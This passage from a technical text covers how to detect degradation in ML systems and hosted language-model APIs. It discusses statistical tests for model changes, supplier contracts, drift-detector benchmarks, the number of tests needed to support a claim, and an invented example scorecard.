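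Detection was slow partly because Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the degradation that users reported, and the overlapping faults produced contradictory symptoms. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. Customers waited even longer for an explanation. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

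Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on live systems. Claude Code had quality problems again in 2026, and Anthropic reverted one of the changes involved on 20 April (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic later ran its automated code review on the changes responsible. Opus 4.7 found a caching bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

A customer with a 20-hour deadline could not have relied on either supplier to raise the alarm in time.

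### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Customers can run their own test by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Because the answers vary at random, the comparison needs a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proceed as follows:

1. Send 25 fixed prompts about ten times each, and save the answers as reference data.
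2. Send the same prompts again later.
3. Compare the two sets with MMD, the kernel test described earlier for batches of inputs. Here the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that serve a particular model) with Meta's original Llama weights. Eleven gave significantly different answers. Each audit cost less than $1, so hourly audits could cost up to $8,760 a year.

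Later methods are far cheaper because they need only one token per answer. Some APIs return the log probability that the model assigned to each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", average the log probability of each token over several requests, and compare the averages from two different times. This detects changes as small as one extra training step. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities.

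Their follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the likeliest answer. At temperature zero, the setting for minimum randomness, an unchanged model alternates between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears.

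If both tokens are equally likely, the chance that $n$ new samples from an unchanged model all give the same one is

$$P(\text{false alarm})=2\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs, which are prompts where two output tokens are tied as the most likely, for 78% of 131 endpoints. They take three samples from each of five prompts. Even if the model hasn't changed, all the samples from a prompt can return the same token by chance, which makes the tie seem to have disappeared. The probability of this is 25% for three samples and 0.2% for ten. An alarm that required all five ties to disappear would be false about once in 1,000 checks.

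Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use more requests and accumulate evidence over time, much as the betting monitors do. In the table, AUC shows how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones:

| Test | Requests per check | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | About 250 | Under $1 per audit | 77.4% median power |
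| Log probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | AUC of 91.5 |
| Border inputs | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 90 |
| Behavioural fingerprints | 800 | Not stated | Four of five kinds of change at the next check |

The lowest price is misleading for anyone with a deadline, because at one request an hour, ten samples take ten hours to collect. Ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year and complete a check every hour. With hourly fingerprints, Leshin and colleagues detected a new model or quantization at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. In the running example, that delay would leave 2 hours for the decision and the fallback.

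Both of Chauvin's teams found changes in live services. The first team used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The second team used border inputs and found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. Most of the other changes remain unexplained.

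A sensitive test also detects harmless changes. Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about one hosting company, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Another host's answers varied so much that almost every check raised an alarm. These tests are therefore suited to giving a first warning, like the input monitors described earlier.

The owner can check whether a change does harm by testing the model on a fixed set of its own cases with known answers. If a supplier's update raised the example model's error rate from 4% to 9%, a test on 300 stored cases would usually reveal it, as in the earlier audit. The owner could see this within minutes, without waiting 6 hours for true outcomes. Because the cases don't change, a shift in the customers can't have caused the rise.

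Each case may need several runs. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites research on downloadable models in which a single run missed 42% of the items whose results had reliably changed. The scoring method matters too. In the paper's own tests, one upgrade lost 3.9 points on following instructions under strict scoring but 0.04 points under loose scoring. The strict score is the relevant one if software reads the model's answers.

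*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest supplier could recognise test prompts and send them to the original model. Test prompts are harder to recognise when they resemble ordinary requests. Ordinary product decisions can also hinder testing. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through the gateway OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which makes one-token tests more expensive.

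### What to agree at a boundary

Larsen and Moghaddam propose a four-part contract wherever data pass from an AI component to another part of the system. It covers the type of output, a confidence specification, the update frequency and the fallback. This is a good start, but it doesn't require anyone to warn anyone else. For the device scores, the example owner and its supplier could agree on the following:

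| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Version notice | 14 days before a planned change, with the old version available for another 30 days; within an hour of an emergency change |
| Output and confidence | A fraud probability from 0 to 100; of payments that score about 60, between 55% and 65% turn out to be fraud each month |
| Update frequency | At most one new version a month |
| Fallback | A simple rule replaces the score, and every record shows this |
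| Alarm forwarding | Within 15 minutes, even if unconfirmed, with the likely onset, the version and the affected outputs; an all-clear afterward |
| Deadlines | An alarm within 12 hours of onset and a fallback within 14 |
| Responsibility | A person on call at each company, and a rule for who pays to correct wrong decisions |

One of Larsen and Moghaddam's examples of a confidence specification is a precision of at least 0.92, which means that at least 92% of the cases a model flags are correct. A safety detector could meet this while missing most of the real dangers, so the contract should also limit missed cases and state who measures them and over what period.

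Some fallbacks hide the problem from the next system. Larsen and Moghaddam list a "cached last-known-good" value as an option. If the supplier kept sending yesterday's score for each device, the distribution of scores would look normal and the owner's monitor would not raise an alert. Each score should therefore include the time the supplier calculated it.

The deadline has to run from when the drift starts at the supplier. If each company measured its deadline from when it first received bad data, both could meet their deadlines while the customer waited for the combined time. A shared feature store needs a single owner, because otherwise every operator may assume that another is handling the alarm.

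Most customers cannot negotiate such terms with a large model supplier, but they can choose a fixed version name where one exists, run their own tests and keep a second supplier ready. Some hosts also make verification easier. Replicate, for example, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available.

### Why organisations don't share this information

Even willing partners may not know what to report. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical workplace chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. The remark eventually leads to a formal report. Each component may have worked as its maker intended,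 in which case no maker would have had a fault to report.

Neumann and Singh distinguish effects that build up through components from those that build up through the organisations controlling them. They identify three features of AI supply chains that make both hard to trace. Components can interact so closely that nobody can isolate any one component's contribution. Each organisation sees only its own part, and publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal the filters and instructions that others add. The chain can also change from one request to the next, especially when an AI agent chooses its own tools. They argue for auditing whole chains but don't measure how often cascades occur.

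Commercial interests are a further obstacle. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either directly or through clauses about competing products. A customer that tests its supplier thoroughly could therefore breach its contract.

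Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would make disclosure less voluntary. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable change in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a safety filter would require a public log entry within a fixed period. They also want legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they accept that suppliers might keep behaviour stable on the test prompts while it drifts elsewhere.

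Customers could also pool their tests. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests community-run observatories that collect answers from hosted models and share them among developers. Companies would split the cost of shared tests, and many could learn of a change at once. Each would still need its own stored test cases, because an update may ruin one company's product without affecting another's.

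## Testing whether the requirement is met

In the running example, when the error rate jumps from 4% to 9%, a fallback must be in full use within 20 hours and after at most 1,000 extra errors. Both limits count from when the shift starts, so a tester creates the shift by altering recorded data from a chosen moment onward, then lets the whole system respond.

### One test from start to finish

The tester uses a copy of the system that makes no real decisions:

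1. Replay several weeks of recorded payments in their original order, from a period with an error rate of about 4%. Any alarm at this stage is false.
2. Release each outcome 6 hours after its decision, as in production. If the monitor can read outcomes sooner, the test leaves out almost a third of the deadline.
3. Start the shift at a random hour that the people on call don't know.
4. Let the alarm, the decision and the switch to the fallback run as they normally would. The clock can run fast while the system waits for outcomes, but the switch must take as long as it really takes.
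5. Replay the same payments without the shift and subtract the errors. The difference is the loss that the shift caused.

The record of one test might look like this:

| Event | Hours after onset | Extra errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| First outcomes arrive | 6 | 300 |
| The monitor raises the alarm | 9 | 450 |
| The person on call approves the switch | 11 | 550 |
| The fallback handles every decision | 15 | 750 |

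The tester also records false alarms and the peak loss, which is the largest number of errors in any one hour. A botched switch that made every decision wrong for ten minutes would add about 160 errors, but the total might still be under 1,000.

A system that always switched at hour 20 would make 1,000 extra errors on average, so it would exceed the limit in about half the tests by chance. To stay within the limit 95% of the time, it has to switch by about hour 19.

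Testing the repair takes longer. Solozobov points out that regulated financial firms face deployment delays from quality assurance and manual validation, on top of the delay in labels. The test should therefore time the repair until the new model is in use, not just until training finishes.

### Choosing the shifts

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes four ways to inject a shift into real data. The tester can drop some cases of one class, relabel one class as another, rearrange the input columns, or drop every case in which a chosen feature is above its median. For a gradual shift, the share of altered cases rises steadily from 0 to 100%.

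The method first shuffles the data to remove any existing drift. Shuffling also removes the daily and weekly cycles that cause false alarms in production, so a test of the requirement should keep the data in its original order.

Reversing the right answers in a random 5.4% of the example model's cases raises its error rate from 4% to 9% without changing any inputs. This tests whether the system can contain concept drift. It can't test retraining, because no model can learn random reversals. Testing retraining requires a change that follows a rule, such as a new type of fraud that uses small payments from new devices.

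The tests should vary four things:

- **Size.** Larger shifts are easier to detect but leave less time. After a jump to 14%, the system reaches 1,000 extra errors in 10 hours. Waiting for outcomes takes 6 hours and starting the fallback takes 4, so the example system fails even with instant detection and approval. The owner has to keep the fallback running in parallel or state that the requirement doesn't cover jumps this large.
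- **Speed.** If the error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points an hour, the fallback must take over by hour 63.
- **Subgroup.** The same 50 extra errors an hour can be spread over everyone or fall on one group.
- **Location.** The fault can be in a data feed, the feature code, a supplier's score or the outside world. A monitor that reads the data before the feature code runs can't detect a bug in that code.

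*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) tested nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams to measure how detection depends on which part of the data shifts. ADWIN, one of the nine, detected 43% of shifts that completely changed several classes, but only 22% of those that changed part of one class.

### Why an accurate detector is not enough

A detector can score well and still be too slow for a given deadline. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, detected 97.8% of shifts, but took 4.2 days on average. That may be fast enough for a sales forecast, but the example model would make about 5,000 extra errors in that time. Detection also didn't guarantee a full repair, since retraining after severe shifts cut the forecast error from 0.217 to 0.098, still well above its normal level.

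Benchmark scoring rules can hide long delays. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* starts the time allowed for detecting a gradual shift at the end of the transition. If the example model's error rate took 100 hours to rise to 9%, an alarm at hour 100 would count as correct, although the model would already have made 2,500 extra errors. The average delay also leaves out missed shifts, so a detector that catches only the easy ones can look fast.

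A detector can get excellent scores for speed and coverage by raising alarms almost constantly. In Aguiar and Cano's tests, a detector called EDDM caught 95% of shifts after an average of 15 cases. But on streams with no drift, it raised an average of almost 63,000 alarms.

The response can also do more harm than the shift. Aguiar and Cano compared a model that kept learning by itself with one they retrained and replaced whenever ADWIN, their best detector overall, signalled drift. When the shift affected part of one class, replacement lowered average accuracy from 67% to 50%. Replacement also lowered accuracy for the other kinds of shift, partly because most of the alarms were false.

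*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) makes the same distinction in a table of earlier research, which lists the classic detector papers as evaluating detectors but not the policy that chooses a response. A requirement with a deadline needs a test of the detector and the policy together.

### Uber's fares simulation

Invented faults may be easier to detect or less harmful than real ones. Uber avoided this problem by building a simulation that reproduces corrupted data from real production incidents and measures the effect on its fares model. Corrupting one component of the fare in 30% of sessions reduced incremental gross bookings by 0.23%. Gross bookings are the total that customers pay, and "incremental" presumably means the part added by better pricing.

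This expresses the loss in money, which is more useful to the owner than a drift score for setting a tolerance. Uber estimates that an incident like its 45-day fares fault, which affected 10% of sessions, would cost millions of dollars. If the loss were proportional to the share of corrupted sessions, it would be about 0.08% of incremental bookings in the affected cities. But Uber doesn't report a simulation at 10%, and the loss may not be proportional.

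The simulation measures damage but not response time. Uber could test the full process by feeding the same corrupted data through its monitoring system, D3, and timing everything up to the repair. Uber says early detection saved tens of millions of dollars, but that figure combines simulated damage with its uncertain estimate of how much faster D3 detects faults.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the system handles a share $p$ of shifts in time. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $p^n$. For $p=0.95$,

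$$0.95^{58}\approx 0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

A system that handled fewer than 95% of shifts in time would pass 59 tests in a row less than 5% of the time. If a system passes all 59, the assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it will handle at least 95% of such shifts in time. Twenty passes in a row would support a claim of only 86% at the same confidence.

| Claimed share handled in time | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
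|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The assessor must choose the row and the number of permitted failures before testing. If the team changes the system after a failure, the changed system needs 59 new tests. Even a system that handles 99% of shifts in time has only a 55% chance of passing all 59.

The tests also have to be independent. Replaying the same week 59 times with the same shift is little better than testing once, so each test needs a different stretch of data and a new random start time for the shift.

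The claim covers only shifts like those injected, in the same proportions. If each test had a 2% chance of injecting a type of shift that the system always missed, a system that caught every other type would still have a 30% chance of passing all 59 tests. An owner who wants separate claims for sudden jumps, slow rises and harm to one group therefore needs 59 tests of each.

Testing the stages separately gives a weaker result. Suppose 59 tests show that the monitor raises its alarm in time, and another 59 show that the fallback starts in time. Each set supports a claim that its stage works for at least 95% of shifts, but the stages might fail on different shifts, so both might work for only 90%. Confidence that both claims are true could also be as low as 90%.

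False alarms need a separate test on unaltered data. If the owner permits one false alarm per 1,000 hours and false alarms occur at random, 3,000 hours of data (about four months) with no false alarms would show with 95% confidence that the detector meets that limit.

### Detector rankings change with the test

Recent benchmarks are a poor substitute for such tests, because the best detector depends on the shift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* compared 14 detectors on seven real data sets, with 50 trials for each data set and type of drift. The table gives the average rank of five of them, where 1 is best:

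| Detector | Rearranged inputs, sudden | Relabelled class, sudden | Filtered inputs, sudden | Filtered inputs, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| SEED | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| ADWIN | 7.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| GMA | 7.7 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| CUSUM | 11.9 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in the labels. CUSUM's poor ranks in the benchmark may not apply to the running example, because the conditions differ. The benchmark's model learned from every new case, so its error rate could recover before CUSUM had accumulated enough evidence. The model in the running example is frozen, and its error rate stays at 9%. Labels in the benchmark also arrived immediately.

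The ranking of drift detectors can change with the model used, even on the same data. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three detectors on one stream with three different models. They used a common score that rewards rare false alarms, short delays and few missed shifts. With one model, the detector DDM came first with a score of 29.6, although it missed 70% of the shifts. With another model, DDM came last with 1.1, and CUSUM came first with 40.4.

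In the main experiment, with 10 detectors and 16 data sets, no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most shifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised few false alarms but was slow. The paper's combined score multiplies the share of shifts detected, the share of alarms that are correct, and a measure of speed. If neither raises false alarms, a detector that catches every shift halfway through the permitted time and one that catches half the shifts instantly but misses the rest both score 0.5. The second would be much worse for an owner with a deadline.

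*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) compared seven label-free detectors on 11 real data streams. The Image-Based Drift Detector gave the highest model accuracy on five streams but never the largest gain in accuracy per alarm. Measuring accuracy alone favours detectors that raise frequent alarms, because each alarm updates the model, while measuring the gain per alarm favours those that raise few.

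If the owner compares detectors, the detectors should have the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, one may look faster only because its threshold is lower. *What Changed?* tests each detector at its default settings and again after adjusting it to raise no false alarms on streams without drift.

### Spotting a monitor tuned to its own test

A team that adjusts its monitor after every failed test will eventually pass, even if the monitor has only adapted to those tests. Dasari shows that a monitor's settings can be fragile. With the same error threshold, one retraining policy used all five of its retrains before the drift on two random streams and after the drift on a third. Dasari had also calibrated ADWIN on sudden drift, and it never triggered in an early set of 27 runs with gradual drift, where the model also updated itself.

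An assessor can check for this in three ways:

1. Keep a sealed set of tests. Someone outside the team chooses new weeks, onsets and shifts, and the team doesn't see them beforehand. If the monitor passed all 59 of its own tests but only 24 of 30 sealed ones, tuning is the likely reason. A system that really handled 95% of shifts would fail six or more of 30 only about 0.3% of the time.
2. Change the threshold slightly. If a 5% change turns many passes into failures, the setting probably fits the test data too closely.
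3. Include replays with no shift. If every test contains a shift, a monitor can pass by always raising an alarm at about the right time.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tunes each detector on six data sets and tests it on a seventh. Most detectors still did better than with their default settings, so tuning can carry over to new data.

### Drills, shadow runs and missed incidents

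A live drill can test whether the person on call responds to an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, which a replay can't. The tester sends altered records to the monitor without affecting real decisions or warning anyone on call. The fallback should also handle the full load at least once, because a manual process that copes with 50 cases an hour may fail at 1,000. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), 44% of the practitioners surveyed reported taking one to two days to detect and fix a problem, so a team shouldn't assume that it can respond within 20 hours.

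Drills take too much work to repeat 59 times. At 95% confidence, three successful drills show only that the success rate is at least 37%, so drills are mainly useful for finding faults such as an outdated phone number or a missing permission.

In a shadow run, the monitor receives a copy of live data, but its alarms don't trigger any response. This measures false alarms under real daily and weekly cycles, which matters because few monitoring tools come with evidence from live use. Real shifts are too rare to measure how many the monitor misses, but the tester can measure this by injecting shifts into the copied data.

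Missed incidents are hard to find because they leave no alarm in the log. Once all outcomes have arrived, the owner should calculate the error rate for each past week and group, look for periods when the rate exceeded the limit but no alarm fired, and add each one as a new replay. Uber could replay its 2022 incidents in the same way to test whether its column checks, at their actual thresholds, really would have caught almost half of them in time.

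### A scorecard for the example

The owner sets the pass marks before testing, and someone outside the team prepares the replays. The results here are invented:

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a jump to 9% | Fallback in full use within 20 hours in all 59 tests | 59 of 59, slowest 18.2 hours | Pass |
| Accumulated loss in those tests | At most 1,000 extra errors in each | Highest 941 | Pass |
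| Peak loss in those tests | At most 150 errors in any hour | Highest 124 | Pass |
| Rise of 0.05 points an hour | At most 1,000 extra errors in all 59 tests | 59 of 59, highest 760 | Pass |
| Jump to 54% in a group with 10% of decisions | At most 600 extra errors in all 59 tests | 57 of 59, highest 710 | **Fail** |
| False alarms | None in 3,000 hours of unaltered data | None | Pass |
| Monitor stops receiving data | Alert within 2 hours in all 59 tests | 59 of 59 | Pass |
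| Unannounced drills at night, at a weekend and on a holiday | Fallback at full load within 6 hours of the alarm | 3 of 3, slowest 5.5 hours | Pass |
| Repair after a change that follows a rule | Error rate below 5% within 5 days of the switch in all 59 tests | 59 of 59, slowest 4.3 days | Pass |

The system fails, because good results in one row can't make up for harm in another. With two failures in 59 tests, the assessor can claim only that in about 90% of such shifts, the system protects the group in time. The owner could lower the alarm threshold for that group, but this might cause more false alarms. The team would then have to repeat the false-alarm test and run 59 new tests for the group.
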